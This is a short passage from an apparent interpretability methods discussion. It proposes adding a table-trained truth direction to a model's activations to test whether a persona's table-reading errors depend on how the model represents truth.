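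The researcher could also add the truth direction to the activations for the correct reading and see whether the verdict changes. A direction trained on tables would be better than a general one, because *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that general truth directions work well for detecting falsehoods but poorly for changing what a model does. If the persona answers correctly after the direction is added, its errors depended at least partly on how the model represented the table's meaning. If nothing changes, the researcher may just have chosen the wrong direction or layer.
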